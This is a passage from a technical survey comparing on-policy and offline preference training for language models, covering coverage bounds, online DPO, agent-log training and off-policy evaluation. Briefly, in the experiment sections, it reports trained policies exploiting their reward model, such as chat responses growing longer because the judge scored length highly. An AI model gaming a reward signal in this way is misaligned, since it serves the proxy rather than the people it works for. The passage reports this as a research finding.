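In each round, the current policy writes n pairs of responses, a judge labels them, and the developer minimises the DPO loss on this newest batch. The reference policy stays the same throughout. If the current policy's weights are a distance r from the target, the distance after the update is at most about

√(constant × C(r) / n),

where C(r) is the worst coverage constant of any policy within distance r of the target. C(r) is at most exp(2r), and it falls to 1 at the target. Suppose that C(r) equals exp(2r), that it starts at 1,000, and that the batch is large enough to make the constant divided by n equal to 0.001.

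| Round | Error before | Coverage constant | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.45 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 7.4 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 0.086 | 1.2 | 0.034 |

An offline learner's coverage constant would stay at 1,000, so by the same formula it would need about 840 batches to reach the error that the on-policy learner reaches with three. Further rounds of the same size would improve the on-policy learner little, because its coverage is already nearly perfect and the remaining error depends on the batch size.

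A better offline algorithm can't remove this disadvantage in the worst case. Kim and colleagues constructed a problem with one prompt and d responses, where the target policy is close to uniform but the starting policy almost never produces some of them. They proved that any estimate based on n pairs from the starting policy has an expected error at least proportional to √(C/n), ignoring factors that depend on d. If another model wrote the dataset, that model's coverage replaces the starting policy's in this bound.

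To reach an error of ε, offline learning therefore needs on the order of C/ε² pairs. The on-policy method needs on the order of C × log(R/ε) or R²/ε², whichever is larger. If the coverage constant C is 1,000 and ε is 0.01, offline learning needs about 10 million pairs. Because C is at most exp(2R), R must be at least 3.45 in this example. At that value of R, R²/ε² is the larger term, and the on-policy method needs about 120,000 pairs, roughly 80 times fewer than offline learning.

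These figures leave out large constants. The bound for the on-policy method includes a factor of 52 and another that grows at least as fast as d². It describes how the number of pairs needed scales, but a developer can't use it to decide how many to collect. Under a slightly stronger assumption about how coverage changes, the best schedule for collecting pairs uses a large batch at the start, when coverage is poor, smaller ones in the middle, and another large one at the end for precision.

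### Two rounds with a designed dataset

Kim and colleagues also proposed a hybrid method that removes the dependence on the starting policy's coverage. Before training, the developer computes a G-optimal design, a fixed distribution over prompts and responses chosen to make the largest uncertainty about any response as small as possible. In each of two rounds, half of the pairs come from this design and half from the current policy.

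After the first round, the learner has a reasonable estimate in every feature direction, so its own samples cover the target well. The second round makes the estimate accurate where the target policy puts its probability. The number of pairs needed grows as d × R²/ε² (with the error weighted by how much the target's features vary), which does not include C.

The hybrid would be difficult to use with text. Computing the design means considering every possible response to every prompt, which is feasible for a list of 100 actions but not for paragraphs. The design might also include responses that the starting model would almost never write. Kim and colleagues tested repeated on-policy training in their language-model experiments, but not the hybrid.

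### Experiments with repeated rounds

The researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the judge. The on-policy version trained for five rounds, while the offline version made five passes through the data from the first round, so both began with the same responses and labels. The on-policy model improved rapidly, but the offline model stopped improving early and began to get worse after the first pass.

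They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat with three methods and a modified version of one. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 32.0%. Preference distillation trains on the reward model's estimated probability that a response wins, instead of a single label. REBEL trains the policy to predict differences in reward.

| Method | Fixed data | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
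|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3% | 39.8% | 45.4% | not run |
| Preference distillation | 36.5% | 37.9% | 44.0% | not run |
| REBEL | 33.9% | 40.8% | 43.8% | 42.9% |
| REBEL with calibrated rewards | not reported | 39.0% | 42.7% | 44.1% |

Fresh samples helped every method that had an offline version, although three passes of offline DPO beat a single round of on-policy DPO.

REBEL's decline after round 3 fits the theory's prediction. REBEL uses the previous round's policy as the new reference, so each round multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/β) again. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by β, the better one is 2.7 times as likely after one round and 148 times as likely after five. In the long run, the policy would always give the same answer. The calibrated version subtracts some of the reward that earlier rounds built into the policy.

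The labels in these experiments came from a reward model, so they added no new human judgements. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the policy will therefore move toward whatever the reward model scores highly. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) likewise states that online DPO's objective approaches that of RLHF as the number of on-policy samples grows, but the reward model's errors remain.

### When the starting model never gives a good answer

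Poor coverage is still a problem at the start of on-policy sampling. Kim and colleagues' theorem requires the batch size to exceed the order of C, so that the first batch contains some information about the target. A much smaller batch may contain no good response, and the first update would then have nothing to reinforce.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, asked whether a cleverer search could help. They separately counted the responses for which the learner requests a reward and the responses it samples from the model. They measured coverage as single-policy coverage of the ideal policy.

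Online DPO can be inefficient by both measures because it receives rewards only for the responses it produces. XPO, an earlier variant, adds a bonus for unusual responses, and the number of rewards it needs grows as d²/ε² regardless of coverage. However, nobody knows how to solve its training problem efficiently, even for policies with fixed features.

Foster and colleagues proved that such a method can't avoid this computation. In their construction, one prompt has a single hidden response with a high reward. A learner that requests rewards for only a small fraction of the possible responses must either sample from the starting model until this response appears or search for policy weights that make it likely. Sampling takes about as many draws as the coverage constant, and the computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the number of features. Active exploration can reduce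 the amount of feedback, but it still needs a model that sometimes gives a good answer.

Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to this limit:

1. It draws many pairs from the starting model and requests rewards only when two responses differ in a way that the earlier labels have not covered. There are few such differences, so drawing more pairs does not require many more labels.
2. It fits a reward model to the labels. To write a response, it samples repeatedly from the starting model and accepts a sample with a probability that rises with its estimated reward. It ignores estimated differences in reward for which there is too little evidence.
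3. It requests rewards for the new responses, adds them to the data, and repeats the second step.

The number of rewards depends on the number of features but not on coverage, while the number of samples grows in proportion to the coverage constant. After training, the final policy still works by filtering the starting model's samples, so with a coverage constant of 1,000, it may need on the order of 1,000 samples for each answer.

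Exploring one token at a time can reduce this computation. Foster and colleagues proved that if a model that generates text token by token can represent the ideal policy, the computation required can depend on coverage of individual tokens instead of whole responses. In the earlier 200-token example, the ratio was 1.05 for each token and 17,000 for the whole response.

Experiments with language models also suggest that the starting probability of the rewarded behaviour matters. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models that received a reward only when they produced a particular quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced it about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned the behaviour. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it. At these starting rates, the chance of no success in 100 samples is about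 3% for the first model and 61% for the second. The unmodified Qwen3-8B also lacked coverage and failed, so size alone does not explain the difference.

The exact threshold probably depends on the task, the number of samples and the training method. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that any method using only final-outcome rewards may need exponentially many of them in the worst case to improve much on the starting model. But theory gives little help in choosing a method for ordinary cases. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes that most existing guarantees either assume a uniform starting policy or can't rule out poor results even with a good starting model.

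### Why next-token training can give good coverage

If reinforcement learning depends on the starting model, it would help to know why pretrained models cover good answers. Developers train these models to predict the next token, not for coverage, and judge them by cross-entropy, which is the average negative log-probability a model gives to real text.

*The Coverage Principle*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, offers an explanation based on the model's coverage profile, which is the share of the data's responses that are at least N times less likely under the model than in the data. This share determines roughly how often best-of-N sampling will fail to match the data.

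Cross-entropy is a poor guide to the coverage profile because it is an average, while coverage depends on the worst cases. Suppose one model gives every good response an eighth of its correct probability. Its KL divergence, averaged over the data, is log 8, or about 2.1. Another model is exactly right on 90% of the data but makes the other 10% of responses 22,000 times too rare. Its divergence is about 1, so it has the better cross-entropy. But with 16 samples per prompt, the second model will almost never find the responses in that 10%, while the first has a good chance of finding any of them.

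A low KL divergence guarantees some coverage, because the share of uncovered responses is at most KL / (log N − 1). But the divergence of a whole response tends to grow with its length. If it is 20 nats, the formula guarantees that less than 10% of responses are uncovered only when N exceeds about 10⁸⁷.

Actual coverage is often much better than this formula suggests because the training loss is logarithmic. If a model makes 500 of 10,000 training examples at least 1,000 times less likely than the true distribution does, its loss on each of them is higher than the true distribution's by at least log 1,000, or about 6.9. That adds up to at least 3,450. The model can make up only a limited amount on the other examples, because a model is very unlikely to fit a large sample much better than the distribution that produced it. Some other model will therefore fit the data better, and training to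 convergence should select that one.

Chen and colleagues turned this argument into a bound on the uncovered share. The bound falls as the dataset grows, and its main term also falls as 1/log N. It doesn't depend explicitly on response length, which fits their results on graph problems.

They also give a simple case in which cross-entropy fails completely. Suppose the answer to a question is "yes" once in 10,000 times and "no" otherwise. About 90% of the time, a sample of 1,000 answers will contain no "yes", and the best-fitting model will give "yes" a probability of zero. Its cross-entropy is then infinite, even though it covers 99.99% of the answers.

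In experiments on the graph problems, the divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse, so the checkpoint with the lowest divergence was not the best for best-of-N sampling. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed choosing a checkpoint by tournament. For each checkpoint and each rival, the developer counts the held-out examples to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability. The winner is the checkpoint whose highest count against any rival is the smallest. In their experiments, this procedure chose better checkpoints than selecting by lowest divergence did.

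The theory only explains how a model comes to cover its training text, so it doesn't help if that text contains no good answers to the questions a developer cares about. It also assumes that the network can represent the data distribution and that training finds the best fit. For one simplified type of model, Chen and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient descent with a single pass through the data can give worse coverage for longer responses, and that limiting the size of each update removes this problem. They also acknowledge that best-of-N sampling needs good coverage, but that the minimum coverage reinforcement learning needs is unknown.

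### When judging is easier than writing

Kim and colleagues assume that each round brings accurate new labels. Ordinary RLHF has no such labels, so their theorem doesn't explain why RLHF should do better than DPO trained on the same comparisons. The shuffled-data test showed that broader coverage doesn't fully explain the advantage either.

Swamy and colleagues' explanation, that judging is easier to learn than writing, applies to this case. In their summarisation experiments, the reward model and the offline policy had the same starting point and were trained on the same pairs. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model chose the best and worst to form a training pair. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred a model's summaries to human-written ones.

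| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The last row shows that a reward model could improve a policy already trained on the same human judgements. Extra training alone does not explain this, because a second offline pass helped the smaller model much less.

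Swamy and colleagues base their explanation on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. They proved that, under ideal conditions, offline training would return the same policies as online training if it considered only policies that are best under some simple rule. They know of no practical way to impose that restriction except by training a reward model first.

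The strongest support for this explanation is still the tests with two-word summaries and word overlap, in which online training brought little or no improvement. Other evidence is more ambiguous. Reward models classified held-out pairs better than DPO policies of the same size, as expected under this explanation, but this doesn't show why they learned better. In another experiment, the starting model wrote all the recorded responses and GPT-4o labelled them. Online training from the starting model was about as good as offline DPO, but a further online round from the DPO model still helped. This pattern also fits Kim and colleagues' account, because only the further round used responses from an improved policy. The two explanations are compatible, and which matters more may depend on whether the judge has information that the original comparisons lack.

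### How often to refresh the data

In semi-online training, a model generates a batch of responses, and the developer trains on it for a while before updating the generating model. This falls between using a fixed dataset and sampling continuously. Lanchantin and colleagues, who use this term, found that periodic updates worked about as well as continuous ones on maths and AlpacaEval 2.

Their results on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, show more clearly that older samples lower performance. The starting model scored 27.8 and offline DPO 38.2. Refreshing the samples every 10 updates gave 43.0, every 5 gave 49.8, and every update gave 50.4. The chat experiment used only 1,000 prompts, and 32 updates covered them all. Refreshing every 100 updates, which was unstable for chat, therefore meant about three passes through the prompts with responses from an outdated model.

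The choice of loss mattered less than how fresh the data was. Lanchantin and colleagues compared online DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO scored 58.1% on Math500, compared with 58.7% for online DPO. It did slightly worse on AlpacaEval 2 and slightly better on Arena-Hard. DPO's loss does not depend on which model wrote the responses, so DPO is easier to use between refreshes.

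Fresh samples did not prevent every problem. In maths, the online and semi-online models varied their choice of tokens much less after training. In chat, responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. Adding a term to keep the probability of preferred responses high did not help, since that probability did not fall much in these runs.

In maths, keeping the reference policy fixed increased the risk that responses would become extremely short, and updating it along with the generating model helped. Kim and colleagues warn against a moving reference, but they want to recover a particular distribution of responses, whereas a maths model only has to reach the right answer.

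The researchers also tested what happens to prompts outside the training set. All the trained models in the table used online DPO.

| Training prompts | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Maths | 58.7% | 36.2% |
| Chat | 35.0% | 62.8% |
| Maths and chat together | 57.3% | 65.6% |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7% | 71.9% |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3% | 78.8% |

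Training on chat made the model considerably worse at maths, even though all its training responses were fresh. Mixing the two kinds of prompt avoided this. The high chat score in the last row may be partly due to a much larger set of chat prompts, so it is unclear whether starting with maths helped.

### What developers use

Developers have used both offline and online training. Lanchantin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that offline DPO had become popular for open-ended tasks because it is simple, while GRPO was widely used for models that reason at length before answering. They cite DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used GRPO on problems with checkable answers and also trained it on open-ended tasks. Swamy and colleagues report that developers of the most capable models almost always train a reward model and then use online reinforcement learning. They name DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 as reasoning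 models trained on-policy. These brief descriptions come from other researchers and do not include how often each developer collected new human preferences.

*OffSeeker* (2026) gives a more detailed account of a smaller project, an agent that carries out research tasks. Its developers chose DPO because online training is expensive. They fine-tuned a model on examples, had it attempt each task several times, and scored the attempts. They paired each of the two best attempts at a task with each of the two worst, which produced about 21,000 preference pairs from roughly 5,000 tasks. The fine-tuned model was both the behaviour policy and the reference policy, so the pairs were on-policy when training began. The dataset stayed fixed after that, so it contained no attempts by the improved agent.

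## Offline training on logged code and agent actions, 2025 and 2026

Researchers trained on logs in the dialogue experiments of 2019 and for ILQL in 2022, and have returned to them for agents because an agent that works with real software is hard to train online. *AgentBrew* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the obstacles. An application such as GitHub comes with no set of training tasks and no automatic check of whether the agent succeeded. Every attempt costs money, may exceed a usage limit and can change real data irreversibly. Simulators avoid these problems but can't faithfully reproduce a complicated application, and agents trained in them have done worse on the real platforms.

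Public archives contain many human-written programs with their test results, so a developer can train a model on these logs without generating or running any code.

### Coverage over many steps

An agent's actions change what it sees next, so a log of one agent's work may soon stop matching what another agent would do. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how soon this happens on software repair tasks. It cut off recorded runs 30% or 70% of the way through, restored the files to their state at that point, and let either the same model or a different one continue. The two models were the 4-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. The table shows how much of the remaining log the new run matched before its first different command.

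| Original model | Continued by | From 30% | From 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| 4B | 14B | 3.2% | 34.4% |
| 14B | 14B | 73.8% | 85.8% |
| 14B | 4B | 8.0% | 39.4% |

After an early switch, the log was almost useless as a record of what the new model would face. The measure exaggerates this somewhat because it counts any difference in a command as a departure, even if both commands leave the files in the same state. The 4B model also departed from its own log quite often because the software running it introduced random variation.

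How well logged runs cover the right actions depends on whether the agent can recover from wrong ones. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two possible actions at each, and the logged agent chose the right action half the time. If a wrong action does no lasting harm, the agent reaches the same situation at the next step, and the right action has a coverage ratio of 2 at every step. If a wrong action can't be undone, only about one logged run in a million reaches the end by the right path, so the ratio at the last step is about a million.

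A repository or database can return to an earlier condition, but the agent's prompt will still contain a different history. Coverage therefore depends partly on how well the network generalises across histories, as it does with ILQL's conversations.

### Learning from programmers' submissions

Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, tested whether models could learn to program from an archive alone. They took 8,321 Python submissions to 609 problems from CodeNet, a public collection of programs with their test results. They trained six models with between 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, none of which had received instruction tuning. The recorded result determined each submission's reward:

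| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passed all tests | 1 |
| Failed tests | −0.1 |
| Ran out of time or crashed | −0.5 |
| Did not compile | −1 |

Training uses groups of four submissions to the same problem, with at least one correct and one incorrect program in each. It subtracts the average reward of the other three submissions from each reward, then rescales the results so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within the group. This gives each submission an advantage, A, and the loss is

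−average of A × log π(y | x).

If a group contains a correct program, one that failed tests, one that crashed and one that didn't compile, their advantages are about 1.6, 0.07, −0.5 and −1.2. Training therefore makes the correct program more likely and the last two less likely. It also makes the program that failed its tests very slightly more likely, because its reward is just above the group's average of −0.15.

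This is a policy gradient, the kind of update that online methods apply to fresh samples. The loss contains no coverage ratio and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. It also falls without limit as the probability of a bad program approaches zero.

The table shows the share of problems each model solved on the first attempt on MBPP, a set of simple Python problems. Every model trained for ten passes through the data.

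| Model | Before training | Peak | Pass at which it peaked | After ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0% | 48% | 4 | 2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 13% | 54% | 2 | 0% |
| Qwen 7B | 64% | 79% | 1 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 56% | 57% | 5 | 57% |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 3% | 34% | 4 | 11% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0% | 9% | 1 | 0% |

These gains are large for training that took between 35 minutes and about six and a half hours on one chip. Offline DPO had solved none of the problems in Xu and colleagues' programming experiment, but those problems were much harder. On APPS, whose problems are also harder, the smallest Qwen model improved by only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points with a single attempt, depending on the difficulty level.

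The peak scores are somewhat inflated, because each is among the best of dozens of checkpoints tested on MBPP itself. Some of the improvement probably came from learning what kind of answer to give. Before training, the smallest model responded to one problem by repeating the question and adding unrelated words. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct programs might have fixed much of that.

### Collapse and its warning signs

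Five of the six models lost most or all of their gains with further training. The smallest Qwen model went from 48% after four passes to 9% after six and 0% after seven. Very low learning rates prevented the collapse but brought little or no improvement.

Anand and colleagues looked for the cause by measuring two variances. The variance of the advantages stayed constant, as they had intended when they designed the groups. The variance of the log-probabilities that the model assigned to the recorded tokens stayed below 0.12 in runs with the lowest learning rates but ended above 3,000 in two runs that collapsed to zero.

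They also propose monitoring the *logit gap*, which is the model's highest score for any token minus its score for the recorded token, measured at each position in a recorded program. The gap started near zero and grew during training for both good and bad programs, but it usually grew faster for the bad ones. A large gap on bad programs tended to precede a collapse.

Anand and colleagues recommend stopping early, before these measurements rise too far. They don't give a threshold, and the variance also rises while a model is improving. A developer who can generate a few programs would probably do better to test each checkpoint on held-out problems.

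In a separate run, the smallest Qwen model reached 42%, and continuing training from that checkpoint on different submissions to the same problems raised its score to 46%. A second replacement set did not raise it further. Both runs got worse with repeated passes, although the decline was slower with the second set. The logit gap returned to near zero each time the submissions changed, so it may mostly reflect how strongly the model has been trained on particular programs.

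### Is human code nearly on-policy?

Anand and colleagues justify using a policy gradient on old data by arguing that human-written code is effectively on-policy for a pretrained model. The model learned from so much human code that it should already tend to write programs like the submissions. The small initial logit gap seems to support this.

CodeLlama's weak result is a problem for the argument. Anand and colleagues suggest that the cause was a poor match between its pretraining data and CodeNet. But they also report that the initial logit gap was near zero for every model, including CodeLlama. Either a mismatch didn't cause the weak result, or the logit gap can't detect one.

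The second possibility is plausible because the gap measures the model's next-token scores after the human's own code. A model can continue a human's program well and still write something very different from scratch. The smallest Qwen model also had an initial gap near zero, but it solved no MBPP problems before training, so its own output was clearly not distributed like the submissions.

So the experiment shows that a policy gradient can work offline for a few passes, but not that the data are on-policy. A better test would be to sample complete programs from each model and compare them with the submissions.

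### Tool use without a checker

CodeNet records whether each program worked. Most logs of tool use don't, so AgentBrew, the method developed by Lyu and colleagues, has to find a training signal in the actions themselves. They tested it on GitHub, the note-taking application Notion and the database system PostgreSQL, using Qwen3-32B for every step:

1. The model reads descriptions of the available tools and proposes general kinds of task. It then looks up real items in the application, such as a repository or a page, and writes specific tasks about them.
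2. It attempts each task. The researchers discard attempts that reach the limit on the number of turns and keep all the others, whether or not they succeeded. This left about 8,500 attempts.
3. The model rewrites each instruction to match what the attempt achieved. If the task was to create a page and a linked database, but the agent created only the page, the new instruction asks only for the page.
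4. Each action receives a credit, and the model trains on the actions with the new instructions, giving more weight to actions with higher credit.

The credit measures how much an action and its result help a language model predict the rewritten instruction, I:

credit = log P(I | log up to and including this action) − log P(I | log before this action).

Suppose the log-probability of the instruction, averaged over its tokens, is −3.0 before any action. It rises to −2.6 after a search, falls to −2.7 after a failed call and rises to −1.2 after the agent creates the page. Each action's credit is the change that follows it, so the credits are 0.4, −0.1 and 1.5. The method replaces negative credits with zero and scales the rest so that the largest is 2, which gives training weights of about 0.53, 0 and 2. Because no weight is negative, training never directly lowers an action's probability, whereas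 Anand and colleagues' method does.

A helpful action doesn't always make the instruction easier to predict. A search result that contains the page's title may do so, while a necessary change of permissions may reveal little about the instruction. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their credit may miss some causal effects, but argue that it protects against badly rewritten instructions because actions then receive low credit. However, the scaling removes much of that protection by giving the action with the highest credit in every attempt a weight of 2, provided its credit is positive.

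The table shows the share of test tasks that each model completed. Rejection sampling trains only on attempts that a language model judged successful. TOUCAN trains on 1.5 million synthetic attempts from many applications.

| Model or training method | GitHub | Notion | PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no further training | 10.7% | 3.6% | 14.3% |
| Fine-tuning on all attempts | 14.2% | 7.1% | 9.5% |
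| Rejection sampling | 17.8% | 0% | 19.0% |
| TOUCAN | 17.8% | 3.6% | 14.3% |
| AgentBrew | 21.4% | 14.2% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, no further training | 17.9% | 10.7% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no further training | 60.7% | 53.6% | 57.1% |

AgentBrew did best among the 32-billion-parameter models on all three applications. Lyu and colleagues give its average score as 18.2%, but its three scores average 19.8%. The tests were small. The percentages are consistent with 28 tasks each for GitHub and Notion and 21 for PostgreSQL. If those counts are right, AgentBrew completed 15 of the 77 tasks, compared with 9 for rejection sampling and 7 for the original model, and it led rejection sampling by only one task on GitHub.

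Scores for partial completion provide somewhat stronger evidence. On Notion, AgentBrew scored 70.1 out of 100, compared with 65.6 when it kept the original instructions and 61.6 when it gave every action equal weight. Adding the worst quarter of the attempts to the training data raised the score from 67.1 to 70.1, so failed attempts contained something useful. Rejection sampling failed on Notion because the judge rejected nearly every attempt, leaving too little to train on.

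Rewriting the instructions can't add actions the model never tried. It also shifts the training tasks towards what the model can already do, so the hardest requests may disappear from the data even though users still make them.

### Rewards for whole conversations

If a log does contain a score for each conversation, a developer can use it directly. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, maximise

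average over the log of: reward × sum of log π(action | conversation so far).

ReFit, a method from Mukherjee and colleagues, weights every action in a conversation by the final reward and needs no coverage ratios. To derive it, they start from the usual ratio-weighted estimate and replace each ratio u with 1 + log u, which is never larger than u. For non-negative rewards, the result is a lower bound on the policy's true value. The bound equals the true value for the policy that produced the log, so with unlimited data, any policy with a higher bound than the logged policy is better than it.

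The bound becomes very loose far from the log. For example, it replaces a ratio of 800 with about 7.7. This makes the method cautious, since it gains little from making a rare response much more common. With a single response per prompt, the exact solution multiplies each logged probability by its reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the tax answers A, B and C have rewards of 0.5, 0 and 1, the probability of the worked answer C rises only from 0.1% to about 0.2%.

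A second version, SWiFt, subtracts the average reward for each task and divides by the standard deviation. This makes some rewards negative, so the objective is no longer a lower bound, and the possible error grows with the largest coverage ratio.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six sets of questions, in three-turn conversations. SWiFt had the highest accuracy in 7 of 12 experiments. On ARC, a set of science questions, it reached 79.9% when the model reasoned before answering, compared with 69.9% for fine-tuning on the best conversations, 64.7% for DPO and 37.7% for the starting model.

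The training reward, GPT-4o's overall rating, did not always improve. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, it fell from 5.87 to 5.59 even though accuracy rose from 27.7% to 70.3%. The simulated user followed a fixed script, asking for an answer, then for deeper thought, then for a final answer. The user's messages therefore never depended on what the agent wrote, which removes one of the main difficulties of learning from real conversations.

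### When one score per attempt is enough

A single score for a whole trajectory makes it harder to tell which steps were good. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) calculated how much harder this makes offline reinforcement learning. They assume that each of H steps has a hidden reward between 0 and 1, and that the log records only a noisy total. Their algorithm uses step rewards and value functions that fit the log to evaluate the current policy pessimistically, then improves the policy.

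To come within ε of the best policy, it needs a number of logged attempts proportional to

H⁴ × C / ε²,

ignoring logarithmic factors. C is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, between how often the best policy reaches a state and takes an action there and how often the logged policy does so. This is single-policy coverage of individual steps, and it can be far easier to satisfy than coverage of whole attempts. In the recoverable 20-step example, C is 2, while the ratio for the whole sequence is about a million.

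Ren and Xie proved that when the log contains only a single score for each attempt, the data any method needs must grow with a factor of H⁴, where H is the number of steps. When the log contains a reward for every step, the known lower limit is proportional to H³. Doubling the number of steps therefore multiplies the data needed by 16 with a single score, and multiplies the lower limit by 8 with step rewards. A similar guarantee holds when people compare two complete attempts, with additional constants from the Bradley-Terry model.

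This seems to contradict Zhan and colleagues' proof that covering individual steps is not always enough when people judge only complete paths. Different assumptions probably explain the discrepancy. If a log always pairs action a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, the totals don't determine the value of a₁ followed by b₂. Ren and Xie assume that the policy that produced the log chooses each action using only the current state. If a₁ and a₂ lead to the same state, such a policy would also sometimes follow a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁.

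Their positive result also requires the total reward to be the sum of the step rewards. Many agent tasks succeed only if every step is right. For these, Ren and Xie constructed a case in which the step coverage constant is at most 2 but the data needed for a task of H steps grow as 2ᴴ. With 20 steps, any method needs more than 260,000 attempts to get its expected shortfall below 1/8, because nearly every attempt fails and a failure doesn't show which step was wrong.

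Real tasks are often easier than this. If the logged agent gets each step right 95% of the time, about 36% of its 20-step attempts succeed. Error messages and partial results also show where an attempt went wrong. But when the log records only whether each attempt succeeded, the developer needs either successful complete attempts or feedback on individual steps, even if the log covers those steps well.

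The algorithm trains a policy and a value function together on old data. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that researchers have hardly explored this kind of method for language models, so there is little evidence about how well the theory carries over.

### Judging a policy before deployment

A developer who can't safely train an agent online may not be able to test it online either. *Off-policy evaluation* uses one policy's log to estimate how well a new policy would do. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes the main approaches. The simplest weights each logged attempt by its coverage ratio, the product of the ratios for its individual actions. The environment's probabilities cancel because both policies face the same environment. As with long responses,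 these products can grow exponentially with the number of actions, and a few attempts may then determine the estimate.

Another approach trains a model to predict the value of each action. It avoids the weights but has to extrapolate to actions that the log rarely contains. *Doubly robust* methods combine the two. For a single decision, the estimate is the average of

predicted value of the new policy + weight × (recorded reward − predicted reward).

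If the predictions are right, the second term averages to zero. If they are wrong but the weights are right, the second term corrects them. When coverage is poor, the weights are too erratic for the second term to correct much, so the estimate depends heavily on the predictions.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to sepsis treatment, where careless testing could kill patients. Every four hours, a language model trained to imitate doctors' recorded choices makes eight suggestions from 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs, and a separate value model picks the best one. On records from 500 patients, the doubly robust estimate of the policy's value was 0.214 higher than for the doctors' policy, on a scale from −1 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300).

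The records contain about ten decisions per patient. If the average squared weight were 1.5 per decision, 500 patients would provide about as much information as ten patients treated under the new policy. Pei and colleagues limit the ratio at each step to 20, which makes the estimate more stable but can bias it. They also point out that choosing among eight suggestions keeps the policy close to the imitating model but doesn't guarantee that the records cover the policy's choices. A second estimate, based only on predicted values, agreed with the first, but this is weaker support than it seems because both estimates use the same predictions.

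The weights are even harder to use with language, because another model may almost never write the logged agent's exact words. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) instead matches a new model's responses by meaning to an older model's human-rated responses, then uses the human ratings to correct automatic scores. This can help with paraphrases, but a new kind of answer still has no close match among the rated ones.

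Liu and colleagues' own method trains a simulator on the log and lets the new agent act in it. Each simulated observation depends on the agent's previous action, so the evaluation can follow paths that differ from the log. But the simulator learned only from the log, so its predictions become less reliable when the agent does something unusual.

Simply replaying the log can be less accurate than always predicting failure. Gonuguntla used recorded runs to predict what would happen if one coding model took over from another. Replay predicted failure in the three cases where the switch led to success, and success in the two where it led to failure. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of the five cases, though five is a very small sample.

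Developers can make offline evaluation more reliable by limiting which decisions they evaluate. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) uses logs from 23 sessions to evaluate only the choice of tool and style at each turn, and does not claim an unbiased estimate of long-term results. A log can cover every option when there are only a few per turn, but it cannot cover every sentence a coach might write.

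Even good coverage doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Doctors give stronger treatment to sicker patients, so if the records don't show how sick each patient was, the treatment may look harmful. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) notes that standard evaluation methods assume the recorded context accounts for such differences. For the logs it studies, in which users chose between language models, deciding which model family to deploy would still require a live randomised trial.
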